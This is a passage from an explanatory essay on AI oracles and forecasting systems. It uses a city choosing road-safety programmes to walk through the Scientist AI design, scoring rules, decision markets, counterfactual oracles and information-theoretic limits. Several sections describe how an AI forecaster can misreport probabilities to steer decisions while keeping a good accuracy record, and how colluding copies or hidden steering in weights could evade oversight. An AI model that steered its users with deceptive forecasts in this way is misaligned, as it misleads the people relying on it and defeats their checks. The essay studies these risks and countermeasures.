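Another commenter in the same thread pointed out that many people want to use an oracle's outputs in obvious ways, such as asking what code to put in a robot and then putting it in. In the city's case, an oracle trained on truth could still exert pressure on the world when used like that, and the pressure comes from the rule "take the highest". The robot question is harder for defenders of oracles because many different programs would be correct answers and something has to pick one. A menu of conditional questions is easier for them to defend, because "If we adopted A, how likely is it that we would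 meet the target?" usually has a single right answer.

### Advice worth following and advice made to be followed

Holden Karnofsky's argument for tools fits the reaction test well. His two-line program does not take what the user will do with the prediction as an input. Similarly, a route planner proposes the same route whether or not the driver will follow it. This supports his claim that a tool has no reason to mislead anyone.

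Stuart Armstrong objected that people's acceptance of a plan still affects its forecast, because a plan works only if people carry it out. In the earlier example, a programme with a 90% chance of success if completed had a forecast of 27%, because residents would probably get it cancelled. Suppose a milder programme would succeed 40% of the time if completed, and residents would cancel it 10% of the time. Its forecast is 0.9 × 40% = 36%, so it ranks above the first programme.

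Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, answered this kind of worry in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can optimise advice for how valuable it would be if people followed it, without optimising it to make them follow it. If unfollowed advice is worth nothing, the two objectives are

value if followed = V(advice)

value of giving it = (chance that people follow it) × V(advice)

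Under the second objective, a system can raise its score by being persuasive. If more skilful wording raised the stronger programme's chance of completion from 30% to 60%, the score would double from 27% to 54%. Under the first objective, the score is 90% however the system words its advice.

The city can get most of this protection by asking how likely each programme would be to succeed if completed and, separately, how likely residents would be to cancel it. The council then has the information about public opinion without anything having ranked the programmes by how well they disarm opposition. However, Drexler's point is about what developers could do, and he also warned that competition might favour systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons.

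### How the Scientist AI separates prediction from choice

The Scientist AI is a detailed attempt to design a predictor whose answers are not chosen for their effects. The 2025 plan proposed training it on an objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues turned this into a set of formal requirements for the central component, the Predictor, but does not yet provide a complete method for meeting them.

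The process begins with contextualisation, which marks every training record as either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, the outputs of computations that someone has run, and proven statements. Most other material counts as communication acts, which record only that a named source said something at a certain time and place. *AI Safety* gives the example of a company stating that its product is safe. The record is evidence that the company said so, but it leaves open whether the product is safe.

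If a contractor claimed in a brochure that programme C halves road deaths, the city's data would record that the contractor said so. During training, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that might explain each record. When a record reports a claim, one of those statements must be that the claim is true. The Predictor then estimates how likely it is that C halves deaths, given that a contractor with something to sell said so. The designers hope that a system trained to explain people's words will not pick up their goals, as a system trained to imitate them might. For the same reason, they don't start from an existing language model.

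Training then pushes the Predictor towards a fixed target, the Bayesian posterior. This is the set of probabilities that one gets by starting with a broad range of theories about how the world works and updating on the data:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

P₀ is the starting distribution, or prior, and Dₙ is a dataset of n records. In the city's question, y is "the city meets its target" and x makes the city adopt A. The training loss is zero only if every answer matches the training target. Poor data can make the training target wrong, but nobody's wishes about the future have shaped it.

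The training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that no part of it may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers bring about. For example, developers could not try out several saved versions on real users and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, since a version could do well by causing the outcomes it forecast. If a deployed forecast changes the world, developers can still add a record of what happened to the dataset for a later training run, as an ordinary observation.

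The ban covers predicted effects as well as real ones, and an example in *Discovering Agents* suggests why. Some researchers had proposed rewarding a recommender system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, so that the system would gain nothing by changing users' opinions. But if engineers fit the model to past clicks, the model may already reflect how recommendations change people, and the recommender can learn to exploit this.

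Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. They consider any relabelling σ of future events that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probabilities. Training must treat a Predictor Q and its relabelled counterpart σQ alike:

chance of training moving σQ to σQ′ = chance of training moving Q to Q′

If swapping two equally likely futures changed which Predictor the training favoured, the training would have a preference between those futures.

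Their main example is a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The published forecast of "up" sets the real chance of "up", as long as it is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could move the number to +10 while staying accurate, by publishing 75% whenever the number was lower and 25% whenever it was higher. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot do this, because it must treat up and down symmetrically. If it publishes 60% at +3, it has to publish 40% at −3, so any pull towards +10 at one number is matched by an equal pull towards −10 at its negative.

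The same predictor could still hold the number near 0, because that target is itself symmetric. How strong the protection is depends on how many such symmetries exist, which the paper does not analyse. The protection requires only the training process to be symmetric, because a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly make asymmetric errors.

Finally, the designers put everything that involves choosing into separate code, called the scaffold. The Predictor takes no actions and keeps no memory between queries. The scaffold can look up information, call other tools, or withhold an answer that seems too risky, and people can audit the criteria it uses. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't, and the same conclusion applies to the city and its oracle.

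### A bound on dangerous Predictors

These rules do not guarantee an honest Predictor. Training involves chance and stops before reaching the exact target, so it could produce a Predictor whose errors happen to serve a harmful goal. The main theorem in the 2026 paper bounds the probability of this.

The designers first specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They then compare answering questions, with the riskiest answers withheld, to answering none at all. A Predictor is dangerous if answering raises the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set amount. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) At every step of training,

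probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The Predictors that random initialisation could produce can be grouped into bands with similar training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. C_bad is a limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If at most one in a million Predictors in each band were dangerous, and training raised that share at most a hundredfold, the bound would be 1 in 10,000.

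The theorem holds because the overall probability is a weighted average of the probabilities within the bands, none of which can exceed C_bad × R_shell. The theorem therefore assures safety only if there is good reason to think both factors are small.

The paper argues that R_shell is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a Predictor vets a mental-health chatbot's replies, and severe harm requires it to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper uses this figure only to give a sense of scale, and its theorem does not assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption in the case people fear most, because a single hidden tendency could produce all 10,000 errors at once.

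According to the argument, C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training gives no information about which Predictors would cause harm. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors if they shared some other feature that it rewards. Neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not confirm the claim.

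The argument for the bound covers only harms that need many errors, or very large ones. If the Predictor wrongly put A at 20%, that single error would lead the city to adopt B. The rarity of coordinated mistakes gives less protection when a decision depends on fewer answers.

Bengio and colleagues also leave several problems out of scope:

- harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power;
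- people who misuse an honest Predictor, and queries designed to trick it;
- data that fail to reveal a hazard, or a prior or dataset that someone has engineered to cause harm;
- a full solution to the problem of getting a model to reveal everything it has learned, including what it cannot put into words;
- interactions between several Predictors;
- the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor.

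The last omission matters most here because a city with a standing order to choose the action with the highest forecast is a simple agent of that kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, then continuing to feed it the observations that follow each action. Consulting the oracle every year and reporting the results back is a slow version of this.

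### When more than one forecast would come true

The commenter who proposed the reaction test explicitly set aside self-fulfilling prophecies, which are the hardest case for the view that truth alone determines the oracle's answers.

Suppose a ministry will help to pay for programme A only if the published forecast for it is at least 40%. A has a 50% chance of meeting the target with the ministry's money and a 15% chance without it. The oracle could accurately publish either 50% or 15%, because the ministry would pay in the first case and not in the second. Programme B has a 25% chance either way, so under "take the highest" the city adopts A if the oracle publishes 50% for A and B if it publishes 15%. The choice between the two accurate forecasts therefore determines which programme the city adopts.

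In the 2026 paper, a published forecast q should satisfy

q = the Predictor's forecast, given that q is published

Both 50% and 15% satisfy the equation above exactly. The Predictor's own task is still well defined, because for each figure that might be published, there is one honest estimate of what would follow. The scaffold chooses between the figures and must use explicit, audited criteria. One acceptable criterion is how closely a forecast satisfies the equation, but the two figures tie on that. Another is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted chance of the harmful event. If the harmful event is missing the target, publishing 50% leaves a 50% chance of it, and publishing 15% leaves a 75% chance, because the city then adopts B. The scaffold therefore publishes 50%.

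The scaffold has now given an answer because of what people will do on reading it, which is steering, even though the answer is true. It has also compared the forecast results of two actions and taken the better one, just as the city does with its menu of programmes, except that the scaffold chooses among possible announcements. The city can at least read the scaffold's criterion and change it, whereas it could not easily inspect a preference inside a trained network.

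Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once published. Suppose that a forecast of 40% or more makes A's contractor complacent and cuts the chance of success to 15%, while a lower forecast makes the contractor work harder and raises the chance to 50%. The scaffold may then publish the figure with the smallest error, which is just under 40%, about ten points below the real chance.

The 2025 plan instead proposed asking for predictions about an imagined world where the AI does not exist or has no effect on anything else. This avoids having to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts, but in the real city the forecast can affect the outcome. If the contractor works hard when there is no forecast, the answer for A would be 50%, and publishing it would make it false.

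Jobst Heitzig, whose 2026 paper supplied the earlier example of the founder and her investors, considers choosing between accurate answers an act. By that standard, the scaffold makes the act visible but does not remove it. The claim that true answers do not depend on what they cause therefore holds only where publishing a forecast does not change the probability being forecast, or where only one figure would be accurate once published.

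### Is the line between predictors and agents sharp enough?

The main criticism in the 2025 thread was that the Scientist AI plan distinguishes too sharply between agents and other systems. A critic pointed out that anyone could train an AI to classify chess moves by quality, and that it becomes a chess player when someone labels its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications", without any change to the model. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to predict Stockfish's estimates is nearly this system, and a simple program turned it into a grandmaster-level player.

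The example can fit the causal definition if the network and the program together count as an agent. But the critic also argued that people can easily make some kind of agent by accident, even without a feedback loop, once an oracle's outputs affect the world in any consistent way. For example, a council that always adopts the top programme has done this without writing any code.

The same critic thought that an oracle might have more freedom than its designers intended. Several theories of the world might fit all the data, each with its own consistent set of answers, and a superintelligent system could pick among them without anyone noticing. The 2026 design partly addresses this by making the target an average over the theories. If two equally probable theories put A at 50% and 20%, the only correct answer is 35%. However, a real Predictor only approximates the target, so it regains this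 freedom wherever people cannot check how good the approximation is. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden process in the Predictor's weights could in principle steer its safety-critical answers while giving coherent explanations for them, but they rely on the bound to argue that this is unlikely.

A system can also learn how agents behave without being rewarded for outcomes. To predict people over long periods, it must understand how they pursue goals and deceive one another. The critic thought this knowledge might "jump the gap", leading a model trained to predict deceptive agents to deceive people itself. Contextualised data should make this less likely, but no experiment in the 2026 paper tests whether it does.

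A defender of the approach answered that agency is a matter of degree. Training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes, measures them over longer periods, connects the system more tightly to the world, and leaves more of the world between the model and the outcome. On this view, a system trained for years to raise a company's stock price would be near the dangerous end, a system graded directly on its outputs would be near the safer end, and the reinforcement learning of language models would fall in between. The defender conceded that an agent could still appear by accident at the safer end, but saw no reason to think this equally likely across the whole range. The critic agreed that the proposals steer training away from agency, but expected essentially all of them to fail with superhuman systems.

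Another commenter asked whether the safer end of the range would still be safer if the systems had to be equally capable. Agency seems useful for hard tasks such as curing cancer, so a less agentic method might need more computing power to do them, and the extra computing power might itself make the system more agentic. The commenter's extreme example was choosing a network's weights at random until the training loss was low, which few people would think safer than ordinary training. The commenter suspected that the net effect depends on how capable the system needs to be, and that it might take experiments to find out.

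## The case that it depends on how the forecaster is rewarded

The defence in the previous section needs an oracle that answers honestly, and whether it does depends on what its developers reward. People who take the third view therefore won't say whether a menu-answering oracle plans until they know what that reward is. Rewarding accuracy doesn't guarantee honesty, because once people act on the forecasts, a forecaster can often score better by changing what they do than by telling them the truth.

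### How accuracy can pay for steering

A proper scoring rule grades probability forecasts so that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. A common one is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, and every other score is negative. Developers train language models to predict text by maximising this score, as *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* points out.

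If an event has probability p and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is

p × ln(p) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

Applying this to the city's eight programmes gives the figures below. The last column uses the quadratic score, another proper rule, whose best possible value is 1.

| Programme adopted | True chance of meeting the target | Expected logarithmic score | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
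| A | 50% | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| B | 25% | −0.56 | 0.625 |
| Any one of C to H | 10% | −0.33 | 0.82 |

The city can grade only the forecast for the programme it adopts, because nobody finds out what the other seven would have done. If the city adopts the programme with the highest forecast, an honest forecaster leads it to A and expects to score −0.69. If the forecaster instead reports 10% for H and 5% for everything else, the city adopts H and the forecaster expects to score −0.33. The city's chance of meeting its target drops from 50% to 10%. The other seven forecasts are false, but the city never tests them. An auditor who looked back over many such decisions would find that the forecaster had an excellent record, because programmes adopted on a forecast of 10% would have succeeded about one time in ten.

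The forecaster's expected score is the same whether a road safety programme has a 90% or a 10% chance of success, so the scoring doesn't favour failure over success. If A had a 95% chance, answering honestly would give an expected score of −0.20, and steering towards H would lower it. With 10% programmes on the menu, steering raises the expected score whenever the best programme has a chance between 10% and 90%.

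Rubi Hudson, an economist at the University of Toronto, gives a medical example in *Joint Scoring Rules*. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. One type of patient would die 90% of the time without the extra care and 20% of the time with it. No single forecast for these patients can be right, because any forecast above 70% triggers the care and is then too high, while any other forecast is too low. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which leaves the patients without extra care. If the forecaster instead predicts the chance of death with and without the care, the right answers no longer depend on how the doctors react. But a forecaster graded only on the prediction for the option the doctors choose expects a score of −0.33 if the patients go without the care and −0.50 if they get it. Its best report is therefore a true 90% without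 the care and a false figure above 90% with it. The care then looks harmful, so the doctors withhold it, and 90 patients in 100 die instead of 20.

Forecasters in a decision market have a slightly different incentive to mislead, because the market pays each of them for improving on the previous forecast. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she reports this honestly, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the forecast for B. If she also pretends that B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A and she is paid for correcting A's forecast. She therefore favours the action whose forecast she can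 improve most, which need not be the one with the most predictable outcome. In both cases, the way forecasters are scored determines which action they want the decision-maker to choose.

### Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result

In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no cleverer accuracy score would solve the problem under three conditions:

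- a single forecaster answers the questions;
- the asker always takes the action with the best forecast;
- the scoring rule is symmetric, meaning that relabelling the outcomes does not change the grades.

Under these conditions, no scoring rule can guarantee both that the asker takes the best action and that the forecaster does best by being honest about it. Their example had two actions with chances of 50% and 25%, the same as programmes A and B.

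With only two outcomes, a symmetric rule gives an honest forecaster the same expected grade for a 10% chance of success as for a 10% chance of failure. If the rule is also strictly proper, meaning that honesty is the only best report, this expected grade is lowest at 50% and rises towards 0% and 100%. The forecaster therefore expects the lowest grade on a programme with even odds, however much the city wants that programme.

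The city could easily give up symmetry, since it knows that meeting the target is good and missing it is bad. People who want to ask a very capable oracle many kinds of question have more reason to keep it, because a symmetric rule lets them grade forecasts without specifying how good every possible outcome would be. Hudson notes that specifying one's values is a famously hard part of AI alignment. Researchers have proposed dropping each of the three conditions in turn, and each proposal has a drawback.

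### Sometimes adopting a bad programme

Chen and colleagues give up always taking the best forecast. In their scheme, the decision maker gives every action some chance and divides the score by the chance of the action that came up:

score = (1 / chance that the city adopts this programme) × ordinary score

The chance and its inverse cancel in the forecaster's expected total, which leaves the sum of the ordinary scores for all eight programmes. An honest forecaster expects about −3.2, whichever programme the city favours. The forecaster can't gain by influencing the city's decision, and a lie about any programme lowers that programme's part of the sum.

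A later paper, *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will neglect the questions the assistant rarely marks, unless those questions count for correspondingly more when they are marked.

Suppose the city gives each of the seven worse programmes a 1% chance and A the other 93%. Its chance of meeting the target is then

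0.93 × 50% + 0.01 × 25% + 0.06 × 10% ≈ 47%

The lottery lowers the city's odds of success by about three percentage points, and the city now also multiplies the score on a rare branch by 100. If the lottery picks C, which had an honest forecast of 10%, and C succeeds, the forecaster scores 100 × ln(0.1) ≈ −230. When the city adopts A, as it usually does, the forecaster scores about −0.75. Cutting the chance of each bad programme to 0.01% would bring the city's odds back to almost 50%, but would multiply the rare scores by 10,000. If the scores are payments, the possible loss grows without limit as the chances shrink. A decision maker with a fixed budget must therefore give each branch a chance at least equal to the most it could owe on that branch, before weighting, divided by the budget. Training an AI this way raises a similar problem, since a developer who tests a branch one time in 10,000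 needs an enormous amount of data to learn anything from it.

The city cannot exempt the programmes it dislikes most from the lottery. If two forecasters disagree only about H and the city never adopts H, both expect the same score from any given report. No scoring rule can then make a different report uniquely best for each of them. Chen and colleagues use this argument to show that a scoring rule can reward honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being chosen.

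They also concede that decision makers probably won't follow the lottery's result. A manager who has just learned that one developer is faster wants to hire that developer, and a promise to hire the slower one now and then is "simply not credible". A city council would likewise struggle to explain why it had adopted a road safety programme with a 10% chance of working. Once the forecaster suspects that the council will ignore the lottery when it picks H, the forecaster again has an incentive to steer the council's choice.

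### Paying for results

The second option is to give up symmetry and tell the forecaster which outcomes are good. Othman and Sandholm found that this works when there is one good outcome and one bad one. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out the general case, in which an expert recommends an action and forecasts its result. They prove that every workable payment scheme amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project.

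One simple version, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0, is

score = forecast × result − ½ × forecast²

An honest forecast of p then has an expected score of ½p², which is 0.125 for A, 0.031 for B and 0.005 for each of the others, so the forecaster now wants the city to adopt A. The score works like buying shares that each pay 1 if the city meets its target, at a price that rises as the forecaster buys more. A forecaster who thinks a share in A is worth 0.5 stops buying when the price reaches 0.5, so the size of the purchase reveals the forecast.

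The city can follow the advice every time, without a lottery, but it can then strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the recommended action, its expected value to the city. If it also paid the expert for getting other details right, such as how much the result might vary, the expert would again lean towards actions with predictable details. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an extreme case in which the best action leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability, while another action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under the quadratic score, an honest expert earns 1/m for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one. Oesterheld and Conitzer also warn against letting any expert sell shares short when there are several experts, since a short seller would profit if the project failed.

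Under this scheme the forecaster openly optimises a goal. It gains whenever the city meets its target, however that happens, so any mistake in the target becomes part of the forecaster's goal. If the target counts deaths recorded by the police, for example, the forecaster also gains when the police leave some deaths unrecorded. Hudson adds that the results of an action may change what the decision maker wants, or their ability to report it honestly, which would corrupt the payment. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a related difficulty with human experts in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*. The experts may have to spend money to find out anything useful, and the client never learns how much they spent.

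Rewarding the forecaster for results therefore removes its conflict with the city by making it a planner for the city. That may be acceptable from a consultant who wants the client's firm to do well, but it defeats the purpose for people who chose an oracle to avoid building an AI with goals.

### Grading the answers that nobody reads

The forecasts in the eight-programme example affect the outcome only by changing which programme the city adopts. Some forecasts also change the outcome directly. In an example from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected logarithmic score, −0.33, so the score gives the forecaster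 no reason to prefer the one that makes a run unlikely. The forecaster gets its best expected score, −0.25, by exaggerating the risk. It announces about 97%, which makes the true chance of a run about 94%.

The same paper proves that this is the normal situation. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never an accurate one, unless it is a forecast of certainty. Its error is at most

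L_f × L_G / γ

where L_f measures how strongly the forecast moves the true probabilities, L_G how steeply the expected score changes with the forecast, and γ how sharply the expected score curves. For questions with two outcomes, developers can design a scoring rule that makes this limit as small as they like, as long as the forecast's influence is bounded. They can't do so with three or more outcomes. In simulations with the quadratic score, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

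Those results assume that the forecaster finds the report with the best score, taking into account how the report changes the outcome. Training may not produce such a forecaster. Suppose developers repeatedly fit the bank forecast to what happened after the previous forecast, as if the forecast hadn't affected it. Any starting forecast below 60% will then move to 10%, and any above 60% will move to 90%. The final forecast is accurate because training doesn't reward the forecaster for changing the outcome, but what happens to the bank still depends on the starting forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions* shows that several methods of this kind, as well as prediction markets, lead to accurate or nearly accurate forecasts. Whether the system steers therefore depends on the training method as well as the score.

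Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, suggests paying human experts a flat fee, which gives them no reason to move the outcome, and fining them if an audit finds a false report. Bigger lies would be more likely to fail the audit. Chan is unsure how to fine an algorithm, though, and admits that an auditor who can spot a false forecast must already know something about the truth. The city's auditor would have to know how well programmes that nobody has adopted would work.

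Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which gets a grade only when nobody reads its answer. On a small random share of occasions, the answer stays hidden from people while an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores it. On all other occasions the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote. The oracle does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. It gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because it never gets a reward when it has any. (A second design in the same paper limits how much the oracle can write instead.)

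Conditional questions fit this scheme only if somebody then tries the branch in question. Armstrong and O'Rourke's own example is asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, whenever it stays hidden, people go ahead and test the treatment. The city would have to do the same with its programmes. Suppose it hides the report 5% of the time and then falls back on its usual choice, B. Only the forecast for B would ever earn a reward, and the oracle could say anything about the other seven. To get honest forecasts for all eight, the city has to draw a programme by lot whenever the report is hidden. The average programme on the menu has a chance of about 17%, so the city's overall chance is

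0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 17% ≈ 48%

This gives up about as much as the lottery that Chen and colleagues propose, and the city tests each programme about once in 160 consultations. The city's promise is easier to keep, however, because it draws lots only when it hasn't read the report, so it never has to adopt a programme after reading that it is bad.

The drawback of hiding the answers is that the forecasts describe what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on the forecasts that nobody read, but not on those that people read.

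This could lead the city to choose the wrong programme. In the earlier ministry example, A had a 50% chance, but only if a high enough published forecast brought in the ministry's money. When the report stays hidden there is no money, so the counterfactual oracle would report 15% for A. The city would then choose B, at 25%, instead of A. It would make this mistake without anyone steering it, because the answers describe what happens when the report is hidden rather than when it is published.

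### Two forecasters in a contest

*Joint Scoring Rules* drops the remaining condition and uses at least two forecasters. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals:

score of forecaster 1 = accuracy of 1 − accuracy of 2 (with two forecasters)

As before, the city grades both forecasters on the programme it adopts. Their scores always add up to zero. If the city adopts a very predictable programme, both forecasters become more accurate and the gains cancel, so neither benefits any longer from steering the city towards a programme that is easier to predict.

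Hudson's main theorem combines this score with a decision rule in which the decision maker compares only the most favourable forecast for each action and chooses the action with the best one. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no forecaster can do better by changing only their own report. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action they would most prefer if they knew the truth, and all the forecasters report honestly about that action.

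The proof begins by noting that an honest forecaster can never expect less than zero, since no rival can be more accurate than the truth. As the scores add up to zero, everyone must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. It remains to show that any lie that changes the decision would give somebody a chance to do better than zero. In the city's case, there are two kinds of lie to rule out:

- Suppose both forecasters understate A at 5% so that the city adopts H. Forecaster 1 can switch to the true 50%. The city counts only the higher figure, so it adopts A. Forecaster 1 then expects −0.69 on accuracy and forecaster 2 expects −1.52, which puts forecaster 1 ahead by 0.83.
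- Suppose both overstate C at 90%, when its true chance is 10%. Forecaster 1 can switch to 10%, and the city still adopts C because it counts the other forecaster's 90%. Forecaster 1 wins by 1.76.

Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only contests of this form can provide the guarantee. An incentive to be honest about conditional questions is therefore unlikely to appear unless developers build it in.

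The guarantee is much weaker for the programmes that the city does not adopt. If both forecasters report 50% for A, one of them could report anything from about 8% to just under 50% for B, whose true chance is 25%, without losing anything. If it went below about 8%, the rival could claim slightly more than 50% for B, so that the city adopted B and the rival scored better on average. For H, the safe range runs from about 0.1% to 50%. This doesn't matter if the city only wants to find A. But if A's contractor goes bankrupt the next month, the city can't rely on the old report to choose a replacement.

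A little randomness helps, and the city loses less by it than it would with a single forecaster. It needs to randomise only among actions it would accept if it knew the truth. It could give B a 1% chance and C to H none, which lowers its chance of success from 50% to 49.75% and makes honesty about B strictly better. Another rule always adopts a programme on which the forecasters disagree. This rewards honesty about the whole menu, but a small error by any forecaster leaves the choice to chance.

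The contest can also handle menus too long to read. A decision maker can find the best of a billion actions in about 30 comparisons by repeatedly asking about two halves of the menu and keeping the better one. But to forecast the result of keeping one half, the forecasters have to work out which action people will end up choosing from it, as with the two-year forecast for the junction survey. The contest makes their answers honest, but the answers still involve planning.

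A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose B's chance is really 40%, but only forecaster 1 knows this, while forecaster 2 believes and reports 25%. If forecaster 1 also reports what it believes, the city adopts A and both score zero. If forecaster 1 instead claims 51% for B, the city adopts B, and its chance falls from 50% to 40%. Forecaster 1 expects to win by 0.03, because 51% is slightly closer to 40% than 25% is. As with the expert who knew more about developer A, a forecaster gains by steering the decision towards the action it knows more about. Hudson lists relaxing this assumption as future work, and considers it less worrying when both forecasters are part of one model.

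Two forecasters that shared a goal beyond their scores could also give the same dishonest forecasts and each score zero, as they would if both were honest. Either could score higher by departing from the shared forecasts, but two copies of one system might not.

Hudson tested the contest on small neural networks, with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker tended to choose the actions with the best predicted results. To create a strong incentive to steer, Hudson had training adjust each forecast partly for its effect on the decision. Under ordinary accuracy training, the networks became the most accurate of all on the actions taken. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and when it fell, the decision maker's results stopped improving.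 The forecaster in the city's example likewise has an excellent record, though most of its forecasts across the menu are false. With the contest, accuracy across the menu and the decision maker's results both kept rising.

A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to steer. A contest between two slightly different forecasts from the same network reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for it did. A contest between identical copies did no better than removing the reward. The results held when Hudson switched to a quadratic-type score, used more than two forecasters, or trained the networks on historical data first.

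### Steering that nobody trained for

In those experiments the networks learned to steer because the training rewarded it directly. Developers who train a forecaster on old records give it no such reward, since no forecast can change an accident that happened ten years ago. Hudson describes four ways in which steering could still appear:

- The model might search over possible reports and pick the one with the best expected score, either because developers designed it to or because it learned to. A search over reports to the city would find the one that leads to H.
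- Something other than the training updates might select among models. Developers might keep the version that scores best in use, or customers might buy the forecaster with the best record. A forecaster that steers cities towards 10% programmes averages −0.33, against −0.69 for an honest one, so it would win that competition.
- A model trained only on historical data might learn to aim for a good score. On old records this gives the same answers as aiming for the truth. They come apart once the model knows that people will act on what it reports.
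- Developers might create powerful models by some method that does not adjust them step by step along a gradient, as current training does.

Consequence-invariant training would rule out the second, since it forbids selecting models by the effects of their answers. The third is harder to exclude because the two kinds of model behave identically on all the training data. A commenter under *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a LessWrong post on the same proposal, doubted that incentives from any training limited to cases where the forecast has no effect could carry over as intended to cases where it does.

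How likely each route is in practice is still an empirical question. Hudson's experiments and Armstrong and O'Rourke's used tiny networks, none of them language models. They show how a reward for steering affects a forecaster, and how a different reward can prevent or undo that effect. They didn't test whether a large model trained on old text and records would start to steer when a city began to follow its advice. Hudson names more complex environments and real-world data as the next step.

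A city that suspects its forecaster could test it by adopting, several times, a programme that the forecaster rated unlikely to succeed. Suppose the forecaster reported a 5% chance of success for programme A. If the true chance were 50%, four separate trials would produce at least two successes 69% of the time. If it were 5%, that would happen only about 1.4% of the time. As with the lottery, the drawback is that the city must act on the option its forecaster advises against. Checking the forecasts for programmes it has already adopted would not expose the problem, since a forecaster steering for accuracy reports those honestly.

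## How many bits of influence the answers carry

The city has only eight programmes to choose from, which limits how much the oracle's eight forecasts can influence its choice, however it rewards the oracle. Information theory measures this influence in bits, where each bit halves the range of actions the city might take. Forecasts that narrow the eight programmes to four supply one bit, those that narrow them to two supply two bits, and those that narrow them to one supply three.

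### Influence on the choice

The exact measure is mutual information, which *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes as the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another. For the city,

influence = H(action) − H(action | answer)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, calculated by multiplying the probability p of each possible action by log₂(1/p) and adding up the results. The first term is an outsider's uncertainty, before the report arrives, about what the city will do. The second is the average uncertainty that remains after the outsider reads it.

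The influence can't exceed log₂ of the number of actions on the menu, however long or persuasive the report is. This is because entropy equals that limit when every action is equally likely and is lower otherwise, and the remaining uncertainty can't be negative. The limit is 3 bits for eight programmes, about 10 for a thousand and about 20 for a million.

The city reaches 3 bits only if all eight programmes were equally likely beforehand and the report decides between them. Suppose instead that the city was 90% likely to end up with B, with the other seven programmes sharing the remaining 10% equally. The entropy of its choice is then

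0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(70) ≈ 0.14 + 0.61 = 0.75 bits

so the report can supply at most 0.75 bits. This is an average over very different cases. Nine times in ten the city adopts B as expected, and the report has supplied only about 0.15 bits. When the report instead sends the city to one of the other programmes, each of which had a 1 in 70 chance, it supplies about 6.1 bits. A low average can therefore hide an occasional complete reversal.

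The influence also falls if the city doesn't always follow the report. Suppose all eight programmes were equally likely beforehand, and the city adopts the one with the highest forecast 80% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the rest. The uncertainty that remains after reading the report is

0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(35) ≈ 1.3 bits

which leaves about 1.7 bits of influence. How often people really follow such advice is an empirical matter, which the next section takes up.

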